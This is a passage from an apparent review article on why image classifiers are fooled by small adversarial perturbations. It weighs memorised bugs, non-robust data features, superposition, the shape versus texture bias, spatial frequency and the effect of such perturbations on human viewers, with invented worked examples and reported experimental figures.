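One wrong label in ten is a high rate. CIFAR-10 has fewer wrong labels for a network to memorise, because each picture shows one easily identified object. The squares example shows that memorising wrong labels can make a network fragile even when the patterns in the data would not, but it doesn't show how much of the fragility of ordinary image classifiers arises this way.

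Engstrom and colleagues, replying for the original team, accepted both demonstrations. They said they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that such features exist and cause some of them, so fixing bugs won't make adversarial examples go away. This is a fair reading of their experiments, though it doesn't fit well with their title, which says adversarial examples "are not bugs".

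In Nakkiran's account of PGD, each step mixes a component peculiar to the attacked network with a component that leaks real features. Engstrom and colleagues replied that if only a little leaked, a network trained on the fixed set would mostly follow the visible content and give the shifted labels, whereas theirs did better on the true ones. But in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ run with ordinary PGD, shown in the table above, the network scored 40.4% on the shifted labels and 23.7% on the true ones. Which association the network learns more strongly seems to depend on the norm, the budget and the details of the attack, so this argument can't establish how large the leak is.

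### How often an ordinary attack finds a bug

Nakkiran needed a special loss to produce bugs reliably. Crawford and colleagues measured how many appear when PGD runs without one, using three steps for each perturbed image.

1. Train four more networks in the same way as the attacked one, from different random starts, and average their output probabilities.
2. Compute how far these averaged probabilities move between the original image and the perturbed one. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical sets of probabilities and largest for sets with no overlap.
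3. Divide by the average distance between ordinary images of the two classes involved, say dogs and frogs.

A result near 1 means that perturbing the dog image affects the other networks about as much as replacing it with an image of a real frog would. A result near 0 means that the perturbation barely affects them, so it has exploited a bug.

This all assumes that networks trained alike learn the same predictive patterns, so a perturbation that alters one of these patterns will affect every network in the ensemble. Crawford and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks trained from different starting points end up with very similar decision boundaries. They expect the assumption to fail for some architectures and datasets, particularly where performance varies a lot between training runs.

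They applied the measure to a 50-layer ResNet with standard training on CIFAR-10, and attacked the network with 100 steps of PGD. The last two columns include only successful perturbations.

| ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under attack | Score below 0.01 | Score below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

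Nearly two thirds of the successful perturbations look like bugs under the weakest attack, but hardly any do at the usual budget of 8/255. The pattern was similar on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where the share below 0.10 fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often need a smaller perturbation than data features do, and that PGD tends to alter data features instead once the budget is big enough.

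A small change in the averaged networks' prediction is enough to reach the cut-off of 0.10. If their confidence in "dog" drops from 99% to 95%, with the difference going to one other class, the Jensen–Shannon distance is already about a tenth of its maximum. A perturbation above the cut-off may therefore leave the other networks' answer unchanged, and some of those in the middle may be mixtures.

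The bugs also remain at larger budgets. Every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, and Nakkiran's method found non-transferring perturbations at 8/255 for nearly every image. PGD keeps lowering its loss until its last step, and a larger budget lets it lower the loss further by altering patterns that all the networks use. The percentages therefore describe only the perturbations that PGD finds, not all those that exist.

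After adversarial training, the changeover happens at larger perturbation sizes. On CIFAR-10, 36.6% of the successful perturbations at 8/255 scored below 0.10, and the share fell to 3.5% only at 32/255. The higher share does not necessarily mean more bugs, because far fewer attacks succeed against this network, which still classified 78.8% of the images correctly at 5/255.

The best evidence that bugs and data features are separate weaknesses comes from a different training method, sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly. It never perturbs the images. Crawford and colleagues had noticed that bugs sit in sharp dips of the loss, where a small step in a random direction undoes the attack, so they expected the method to remove bugs. With this training, the share of successful perturbations scoring below 0.10 on CIFAR-10 at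 1/255 dropped from 64.3% to 27.8%, and accuracy under attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. On SVHN at 3/255, the share dropped from 34.7% to 0.2%.

However, the data features were as fragile with the new method as without it. In both cases, the average ℓ∞ perturbation needed to alter them on CIFAR-10 was 0.013, or about three steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Adversarial training raised it to 0.051. A training method can therefore remove many of the bugs while leaving the non-robust features unchanged. The network trained with the new method still had an accuracy under 1% at a perturbation size of 8/255.

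### Three features in two neurons

More data or gentler training might fix memorised labels and sharp dips in the loss. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, is harder to remove. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), it can be the best solution even with unlimited training data, because most features are absent from most pictures and rarely interfere with each other.

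Take an invented network that must keep track of fur, wheels and feathers with two neurons. If the three features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with each feature stored as a direction in the plane of the two neurons:

$$v_{\text{fur}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad v_{\text{wheels}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad v_{\text{feathers}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87) .$$

To store a picture, the network multiplies each direction by the amount of that feature and adds up the results. To read fur back, it multiplies the two neurons' values by the two numbers in the fur direction and adds. For any two of these directions, that operation gives −0.5, so

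$$\text{fur reading} = \text{fur} - 0.5\times\text{wheels} - 0.5\times\text{feathers} .$$

On a picture that contains only fur, the fur reading is exactly right. The readings for wheels and feathers are slightly negative, and the network can set them to zero. Errors arise when someone adds features that don't normally occur together.

| Picture | Fur, wheels, feathers | Two neurons | Fur reading | Wheels reading | Feathers reading |
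|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly furry animal | 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0 | 0.3 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| With some wheels added | 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.1, 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| With wheels and feathers added | 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 | −0.1, 0 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the animal is as furry as before, but the fur reading has changed sign. The readings for the added wheels and feathers are almost zero. Equal amounts of all three features cancel out in this arrangement, so the network produces the same readings for this picture as for one with −0.1 of fur and nothing else.

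With only three features, the attack isn't subtle, because an addition of 0.4 is large next to 0.3 of fur. With many features, each change can be much smaller. Suppose 400 other features each overlap with fur by only 0.05, some positively and some negatively. An adversary can change each of them by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the fur reading. The total shift is 400 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.4, enough to reverse the reading. The arithmetic is the same as in the average of ten thousand weak pixels, but each of those pixels slightly predicted the label. These 400 features may have nothing to do with fur in any photograph, and they affect the reading only because the network happens to store them where they overlap with fur.

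### Testing superposition in small networks

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that compress a list of features into fewer neurons and then try to reconstruct it. The rarer the features, the more of them such a network represents. Representing more features than there are neurons is called superposition. When perturbations were limited to a tenth of the average input's ℓ2 norm, the networks' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per neuron. The researchers were hesitant to say how far superposition is responsible for adversarial examples in practice, since other good explanations exist.

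In 2025, Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on 30 networks with 100 features and 20 neurons each. They varied how rare the features were and attacked the networks along the gradient. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. Conversely, training networks on perturbed inputs reduced superposition. Elimadi (2026) suggests in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that this may be because such training makes small networks drop exactly their non-robust features, so they have fewer features to store.

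Making features rarer changes the data as well as the network, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis think that the change in the data should have made networks with more superposition look less vulnerable, and that their result therefore understates the effect, if anything.

These networks reconstruct lists and do not predict labels. Stevinson and colleagues used a classification task instead. Each input is a list of numbers, several for each class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest total. They could recompute the label by addition after each perturbation and discard any attack that had changed the correct class, so every remaining successful attack was an error by the network.

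When the list was passed through a narrow layer of two neurons, robust accuracy was 98.7% for two classes, 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. With five neurons and the same ratios of classes to neurons, it fell from 92.0% to 33.5%. Robust accuracy therefore depended on the ratio of classes to neurons and, at a given ratio, on the number of neurons.

Stevinson and colleagues also derived the best perturbation in advance from the directions in which the network stores the classes. This perturbation changes each input in proportion to how much that input's class overlaps with the difference between the two classes under attack. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the derived one. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and random perturbations score about 0.

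### Testing it in image classifiers

The evidence from real images is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the last step of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and measured how each attack affected the scores of other classes. One perturbation that made the classifier label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". If superposition shapes the attack, the overlaps between the stored classes should predict these side effects. With two neurons for the ten classes, the predicted and measured side effects had a correlation of 0.89. With ten neurons, enough to give every class its own direction, the correlation was only 0.16.

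This is good evidence that interference shapes the perturbations. But the network with ten neurons was about as easy to fool. With perturbations of up to 2/255, accuracy was 11.5% with two neurons and 13.8% with ten, even though the average overlap between classes fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures rose from 50.2% to 77.2% over the same range, and Stevinson and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that the fragility isn't a side effect of low capacity. The results also count against superposition in that layer as the main cause, because reducing it made almost no difference to the fragility. Earlier layers could still be crowded, which this experiment doesn't test.

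Gorton and Lewis examined earlier layers in an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet. Nobody can set or directly measure the amount of superposition in such a network, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a much longer list. It should do this less accurately when the layer has more superposition. With the same number of active features, it reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, and its error was lower for more robust networks.

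Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for the lower error, but adversarially trained networks might also have less varied activity, which would be easier to reconstruct however they store it. The experiment also tests only whether making a network robust reduces superposition. As Gorton and Lewis acknowledge, it can't show that reducing superposition would make a real network robust.

They also counted the active features in the last of the network's four main stages. On average, an untouched image activated 126, an image perturbed by a single gradient step activated 128, and an image perturbed by PGD activated 351. The increase under PGD is what one would expect if the attack works by nudging many unrelated features at once. But a single step activates almost no extra features and is often enough to fool a standard network, so the extra features may be an effect of strong attacks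 rather than the reason attacks work.

### What each account predicts about transfer

If adversarial perturbations reverse patterns in the data, a perturbation should transfer between any two networks that have learned the same patterns. If perturbations instead exploit superposition, the networks must also store the features they share in similar arrangements for a perturbation to transfer.

Stevinson and colleagues separated these two conditions in their artificial task. When the inputs varied independently, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When certain pairs of inputs always appeared together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a circle in which neighbours tended to be active together, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. All these networks had learned to compare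 the same class totals with over 95% accuracy, so shared features alone didn't produce transfer.

Both accounts predict the transfer observed on photographs. Stevinson and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks with different random starts ended up with similar overlaps between classes, such as "cat" near "dog". The pictures therefore seem to determine much of this arrangement as well as the features.

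This is a problem for the measure that Crawford and colleagues use. In the artificial task with the circle of classes, a perturbation that leaves the true class unchanged changes the answers of nearly all the other networks, so under this measure the error would count as coming from data features. With independent inputs, the same kind of error would count as a bug. The measure actually separates weaknesses that networks share from those specific to one network. A shared weakness may come from the photographs or from a common way of storing what is in them.

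The relabelling experiments are the hardest results to explain by superposition alone. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial perturbations consist of interfering combinations of useful features, and that a new network can learn from these. This might explain the results when both networks store features in similar ways. But Ilyas and colleagues found the effect across five architectures, and the new networks could classify unaltered photographs. A simpler explanation is that the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in photographs.

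Superposition isn't necessary for a sign flip either. The linear classifier that Tsipras and colleagues fooled by changing weakly predictive pixels computes a single weighted sum, so it doesn't store several features in shared neurons. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as a complement to the data account, while Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that it is the primary cause. The complementary view fits the evidence better. Photographs contain many weak predictive patterns, and superposition is a plausible way for a network to hold more of them than it has neurons, though it would also cause some extra errors that no pattern in the photographs accounts for.

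A decisive test would need networks that learn the same patterns from photographs but store them in different arrangements. Stevinson and colleagues came across something close to this when they adapted a network already trained on millions of other pictures to CIFAR-10. The adapted networks reached nearly 100% accuracy, and the arrangement of the ten classes varied at random between runs. If superposition in the last layer governs transfer, perturbations should transfer less well between these networks than between ones trained from scratch. However, the adapted networks all inherit the same earlier layers, so a high rate of transfer between them would be hard to interpret.

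## Shape, texture and fine pixel patterns

The relabelling experiments showed that a small perturbation can carry information about the label, but not what that information looks like in a photograph. Texture that people can see is mostly not a non-robust feature, because it usually has too much contrast for a small perturbation to remove. The two are easy to confuse because image classifiers are often said to recognise a cat by its fur, which is fine detail, while people go by its outline.

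### What a small budget can't erase

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual definitions of silhouette, shape and texture. An object's silhouette is its outline. Its shape is the full set of contours that describe its three-dimensional form, including those inside the outline. A texture is a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so any patch of fur, for example, resembles any other. A picture packed with bottles also counts as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape.

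As an invented example, suppose a cat's fur has light strands (pixel value 160) and dark strands (100), while a ship's hull is smooth. A simple fur feature is the difference between neighbouring strands, which is 60 on the cat and 0 on the ship. With an ℓ∞ budget ε of 8/255, an adversary can darken the light strands by 8 and lighten the dark ones by 8, which reduces the difference to 44. The same budget can add strands to the hull that differ by 16, so the cat still scores much higher than the ship. The adversary can close the gap by 4ε, so the feature reverses only when ε is more than a quarter of the contrast, which here is 15 pixel-value steps. The outline of a dark dog (60) against a pale wall (200) has a contrast of 140, so reversing it would take more than 35 steps.

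An ℓ2 budget lets the adversary concentrate the change on the outline, but this doesn't help much. To level just the two pixels that meet at each of 60 points along the dog's outline, the adversary must change 360 values by 70 steps each. The norm of that change is about 5.2, about ten times the budget of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

Small noise can, however, reverse faint texture. If a black cat sits in deep shadow and the strands of its fur differ by only 10 brightness steps, changing each pixel by 2.5 steps is enough to reverse the feature. At 8/255, or 8 steps per pixel, an adversary can erase the fur texture from the cat image and add a stronger version of it to the ship image than the cat originally had.

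These calculations describe the fur in the picture, not how a network measures it. Springer and colleagues call the information in the image a "pattern" and the way a network measures it a "feature". If a network's furriness score depends on faint details as well as strong strands, small input noise can reverse the score while the fur remains clearly visible.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. Networks did much worse than people on the first test images, which were silhouettes and line drawings. But networks often fail on any picture unlike their training images, so this didn't settle the question. The researchers then made more natural-looking pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

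The experiment used 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. All four networks in the study classified all of these correctly. A technique called style transfer then combined the shape in one picture with the texture of another, which gave 1,280 images. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture.

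When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. This share, called the shape bias, was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 labelled the cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence.

Much of this seems to come from the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Ordinary ImageNet pictures can often be classified without overall shape. A network that only combines evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels, without using their arrangement, had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary pictures, compared with 92.9% for a full ResNet-50. On the repainted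 pictures, its score was 10.0%.

### Was it really texture?

Later work has weakened the claim about networks considerably. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the experiment:

- The transferred "texture" often included colours and bits of outline.
- It covered the background as well as the object, so there was far more of it than of the shape.
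- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Two other papers support the complaint about the background. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly with the amount of transferred texture added back to an initially white background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture from the test images raised shape bias about as much as training a network on repainted pictures did. The score can't be a fixed property of the network, because it depends heavily on how the test images are filled in.

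Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time, instead of putting shape and texture in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall layout, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces and keeps strong edges. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered pictures, and the people chose from a list of words instead of icons. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions.

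| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. The 27.6% is good evidence that the basic ResNet-50 doesn't rely on texture alone, since shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece untouched. The comparison between columns is less convincing, because the manipulations differ in strength. They measured that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape, so we should expect the shuffle to do more damage for that reason alone. Shuffling also adds artificial edges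 between the pieces. Most of the test pictures were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, which probably makes networks look more robust than they are.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found another problem in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Shape bias is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Many of the original images are also hard to make out. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name the texture, viewers' agreement was 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

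Their replacement has 6,000 images, in ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape (such as hourglasses) and ten mainly by texture (such as brain coral). It shows each kind of cue separately and measures how high the correct label ranks among all the network's answers. On this test, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, which is practically even, compared with 0.77 on the original images. Both results can be correct, because only the original images test which cue the network follows when shape and texture disagree. A network could use both cues about equally well and still follow the texture when a picture is covered in it. *The Shape of Events* (2026), which trains a network to rely less on colour and texture, already describes a higher shape bias as a shift in preference, not as proof that the network has stopped relying on texture.

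### Larger models

Larger models and models trained with language rely more on shape than earlier models did, though how much more depends on the test. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues reported that their network came closer than any before it to people's balance of shape and texture. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and compares every patch with every other, whereas older convolutional networks start with small neighbourhoods of pixels and combine them into larger patterns.

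Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, ran the elephant-skin test on vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. When choosing from a list of labels, the models had a shape bias of 52.9% to 73.8%. Rewording the question could move one model's shape bias from 49% to 72% with little effect on accuracy. People respond to instructions in a similar way, though those told to go by texture and ignore shape still chose the shape about 70% of the time.

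Those models are several generations old, but newer tests of vision networks suggest the same. Kim and colleagues found a clear preference for shape in every version they tested of OpenCLIP, trained on captioned pictures, and DINOv2, trained on pictures without labels. The original images had shown no consistent preference in OpenCLIP. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that several recent transformers contain enough information to separate an object from its background even when textures are randomised. However, in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard networks still mostly followed texture on small conflict images, and adding language guidance during training shifted them towards shape.

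A high shape bias may also overstate how well a model recognises shapes. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested models on scenes whose parts are arranged to form a larger object that people spot easily. GPT-4o named the object in 15.2% of the scenes and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2%. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures scores well on the elephant-skin test but named the object in only 14.3%, so ignoring texture is evidently not enough to recognise a shape from its overall arrangement.

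### Two separate questions

Some patterns that people recognise survive a perturbation and others don't, and the same is true of patterns people don't recognise. The table is for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and reuses some invented examples from earlier.

| Pattern | Can people name the object from it? | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Outline of a dark dog against a pale wall | Yes | Yes |
| Fur with strands 60 steps apart | Yes | Yes |
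| Fur in shadow, with strands 10 steps apart | Often | No |
| A cat's whiskers | Yes, with the face around them | Depends on their contrast |
| Average blue value: 0.6 for planes, 0.4 for trucks | No | Yes |
| Average blue value: 0.51 for planes, 0.49 for trucks | No | No |
| Camera flaw of two steps in a patch of sky | No | No |

Most visible texture, like an object's outline, is recognisable to people and survives small input noise. The elephant skin in the cue-conflict images, for example, is robust under any ordinary noise budget. A network that follows it is using a pattern people can easily see, but gives it a different weight than people do. Some faint patterns that people recognise do not survive the noise.

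If non-robust features were mostly texture, adversarial training should push networks away from texture. Kim and colleagues compared 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s with an ordinary one and found no significant difference in their preference for shape or texture. This fits the distinction between non-robust features and texture, but it is fairly weak evidence, because they had predicted the result and counted it as a sign that their test works. The same networks had also moved strongly towards shape on the original cue-conflict images.

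Lu and colleagues increased both shape bias and robustness to attack without adversarial training. They imitated the development of human eyesight by training a network on blurred, low-contrast, nearly colourless pictures and gradually sharpening them. One version had a shape bias of 83%, compared with 34% after ordinary training. Under their strongest PGD attack, this type of training gave 39% accuracy, and ordinary training gave 11%.

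The step that simulates poor contrast vision could have produced both the network's preference for shape and its robustness, without either causing the other. It deletes the weakest components of each picture, whatever their scale, which makes faint patterns hard to learn. By itself, this step raised shape bias to 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone, and it also contributed most to robustness.

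### Coarse and fine detail

Many researchers think non-robust features lie in an image's high spatial frequencies. Spatial frequency is how many times a pattern of light and dark repeats across the picture. A sky that fades from blue to white has a low frequency, and fine hair has a high one. The Fourier transform splits a picture into components of different frequencies, so experimenters can remove the fine ones (low-pass filtering) or the coarse ones (high-pass filtering).

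Networks can learn from fine detail that people overlook. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures that had been put through an extreme high-pass filter. The pictures looked plain grey to people, yet the networks assigned about 50% of them to the correct class out of 1,000. The researchers also added single-frequency patterns to ordinary test pictures. Networks with standard training tolerated coarse patterns well, but medium and fine ones caused many errors.

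A pattern can be hard to see because it is faint, as well as because it is fine. The detail in the grey pictures is invisible mainly because it is faint, and it becomes easy to see when someone raises the contrast.

Frequency doesn't determine whether a feature is robust, either. Fur whose strands differ in brightness by 60 steps is fine detail, yet it survives small noise. The average blue value is the coarsest pattern a picture can have, but if planes average 0.51 and trucks 0.49, a change of less than three steps per pixel reverses it. Goh's test on trucks and frogs suggests that fine detail is still a sensible place to look for non-robust features.

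Training networks against small perturbations can make them worse at handling coarse changes. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on pictures with simulated fog, a low-frequency change, from 85.7% to 55.3%. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the usual limits on perturbation size allow only a very small part of the changes a network should withstand.

People seem to use a range of frequencies about one octave wide (the highest is twice the lowest), which is narrower than the range networks use. *VFA* (2024) found that networks' range narrows as they get larger, and extrapolated that a network with about 31 billion parameters would match people. But size isn't the only factor. Gavrikov and colleagues blended the coarse components of one picture with the fine components of another and asked two vision-language models to name the object. Of the answers that matched either picture,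 52.4% matched the coarse components for the smaller model, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, but only 34.5% did for the larger one, InternVL-Chat 1.1.

### Parts of a dog

Springer and colleagues propose that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to traces unrelated to what people see, such as a camera flaw. The nose texture may look meaningless in isolation, but it can predict "dog" well. It can also be easy to alter, unlike the whole dog. Springer and colleagues call this relationship entanglement.

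To test this, they trained networks on the relabelled sets from Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, so that the networks would learn mostly fragile features. They then tested the networks on robustified pictures, built to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. If the fragile features responded only to separate traces, the networks should do no better than chance on these pictures.

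The fixed relabelled set gives the cleaner result, because leaked robust features can't explain it. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, the network trained on that set scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, depending on how robust the filtering network was. On a nine-group version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11.1%, it scored between 21.8% and 24.4%. The CIFAR-10 margin is small, but robust features lowered the score, so these figures probably understate the effect.

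The main difficulty is that robustified pictures seem to keep some non-robust features, as the replication by Crawford and colleagues suggested. These features may be parts of the visible dog, as entanglement would predict. But the copying procedure might also have carried over fragile patterns unrelated to the dog, and Springer and colleagues' test can't distinguish between these cases.

Springer and colleagues also found evidence in how well perturbations transfer between networks. If networks share large visible patterns but use different small parts of them, a perturbation aimed at the shared patterns should fool more networks. They made perturbations on networks with varying amounts of adversarial training and tested them on standard networks with other architectures. Attempts to produce a chosen wrong label mostly failed when the source network had standard training, but succeeded far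 more often when it had been trained to resist very small perturbations, with an ℓ2 norm of up to about 1/16.

I think entanglement probably accounts for a good share of non-robust features, because visible objects predict the labels most reliably. This doesn't imply that people could recognise the perturbations themselves, which separate experiments would need to test.

### Natural jammers

In October 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Natural Jammers* that non-robust features can also mislead a network on ordinary, unperturbed photographs. They ran a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and sorted them by which network was right.

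| Standard network | Adversarially trained network | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 33,071 |
| Right | Wrong | 5,002 |
| Wrong | Right | 2,140 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9,787 |

They use the name "Jammed Set" for the 2,140 pictures that only the adversarially trained network got right. They think these pictures contain fine patterns ("natural jammers") that point to the wrong class, and that the adversarially trained network gets the pictures right because it is less sensitive to those patterns.

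To support this, they removed fine detail from the pictures, keeping only components that repeat up to 50 times across the image. The standard network's accuracy on the Jammed Set rose from 0% to 31.8%. Its accuracy on the pictures that both networks had classified correctly fell from 100% to 85.1%.

The rise from 0% is less impressive than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues selected pictures that the standard network got wrong, so its accuracy on them could only go up. Suppose a network's answers on 2,000 borderline pictures are effectively coin tosses, and any slight change to a picture causes a new toss. The network gets about 1,000 wrong. Filtering those makes about 500 of them right, although nothing in them was misleading the network. Filtering the other 1,000 makes about 500 of them wrong.

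Fine detail evidently helps the standard network much more often than it hurts. The filter corrected the network's errors on 31.8% of the Jammed Set, or about 680 pictures. But it caused errors on 14.9% of the pictures that both networks had classified correctly, or about 4,930, which is about seven for every jammed picture it corrected. On pictures that only the standard network had classified correctly, a stronger filter reduced its accuracy to 23.7%, a loss of about 3,800 more.

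This doesn't rule out jammers. A random new answer would be right only once in 1,000 times, so the correct class must have scored close to the top in many of the jammed pictures, and fine detail may have caused the error in some of them. But filtering could also correct near misses that had other causes. The recovery rate on the 9,787 pictures that both networks got wrong would be a useful comparison, but Zhang and colleagues don't give it. Those pictures are probably harder, so an even better control would be to train two standard networks from different random starts, filter the pictures that only the first gets right, and measure how many the second recovers. If it recovered about 30%, the original result would be weak evidence about non-robust features.

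The filter also removes visible detail, such as blades of grass, along with non-robust features. It can change pixel values by much more than a small noise budget allows. Some of the recovered pictures may have had a misleading but visible texture.

Cropping gives similar results and raises the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues trimmed 2% from the edges of the pictures and enlarged them to their original size, 738 of the 2,140 pictures in the Jammed Set left it and 873 new ones entered. They call this a paradox because individual pictures easily leave the set, yet its size hardly changes. The coin-toss example predicts this result, because a slight change alters which borderline pictures fall in the set but leaves the overall error rate about the same.

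Zhang and colleagues also tried to transfer the jammers to other pictures. They combined the fine detail of a jammed picture with the coarse components of a picture that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network gave only 0.17% of these hybrids the jammed picture's wrong label, hardly more than the 0.1% expected from guessing. Jammed pictures reassembled from their own components kept their wrong labels 99.9% of the time, which only confirms that the procedure returns the same picture. They conclude that a jammer works only when its fine detail lines up with the coarse structure of its own picture.

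This is plausible, since the pixel changes that most affect a network's answer differ from one picture to the next. However, the receiving pictures were easy, because the network could classify 85.1% of them from their coarse components alone. Fine detail from any picture might fail to change its answer. Grafting fine detail from correctly classified pictures would test this. If the labels of those pictures also failed to carry over, the 0.17% would not be evidence of anything special about jammers.

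The Jammed Sets of different architectures also overlap little, with the pictures that two sets share typically making up less than 15% of the two sets combined. This suggests that many of these errors are peculiar to one network, because jammers that most networks learn from the data should mislead most networks on the same pictures. However, the adversarially trained network used for the sorting also changed with the architecture.

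## Whether people can perceive what the perturbation changes

Researchers often describe non-robust features as patterns that people can't perceive. The argument for this usually has three steps:

1. People give the same answer before and after any perturbation within the budget.
2. So people don't use any feature that a perturbation within the budget can reverse.
3. So people can't recognise those features.

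A viewer can use a pattern and still give the same answer when it is reversed. Suppose a viewer has 5 units of evidence for "dog" from an animal's outline and 0.3 from the texture of its nose. Reversing the texture lowers the total from 5.3 to 4.7, so the viewer still answers "dog". People may also be able to recognise a pattern that they ignore when naming an object. Most people who answered "cat" when they saw the cat with elephant skin could presumably have identified the skin as well.

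It is also hard to test whether people's answers stay the same, because experimenters use a network's gradient to compute perturbations that damage it, and nobody can compute a gradient for a person. People have therefore been tested only on perturbations designed to fool networks. Most networks would also look robust if they were tested only on the perturbations that Nakkiran designed to fool a different network.

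### Small changes that do change people's answers

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 online participants photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose one of nine labels, such as "dog" or "crab". The perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of up to 30, which in a 224 × 224 picture is a typical change of about 20 steps per colour value on the 0–255 scale. Perturbations computed from a standard ResNet-50 barely affected people's answers.

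With perturbations from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at a budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the perturbation targeted a particular wrong class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target class, within the same budget, had no such effect. The disruption was similar for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't depend on rushing people.

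Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random noise of this size does not impair people's recognition. People therefore show the same gap between the effects of random and well-aimed noise as networks do. But people needed a perturbation about twice as large as a second robust network did before their answers changed at the same rate.

The budget of 30 is large for the field. Ilyas and colleagues used 3 on the same nine groups of images. Even with the most effective network, the perturbation had to reach about 9 before people chose the target class 10% of the time, so the experiment doesn't show that people change their answers at the budgets that ruin standard networks' accuracy. It does show that a change much smaller than the difference between two photographs, which is typically about 130 in the same norm, can reverse a person's answer.

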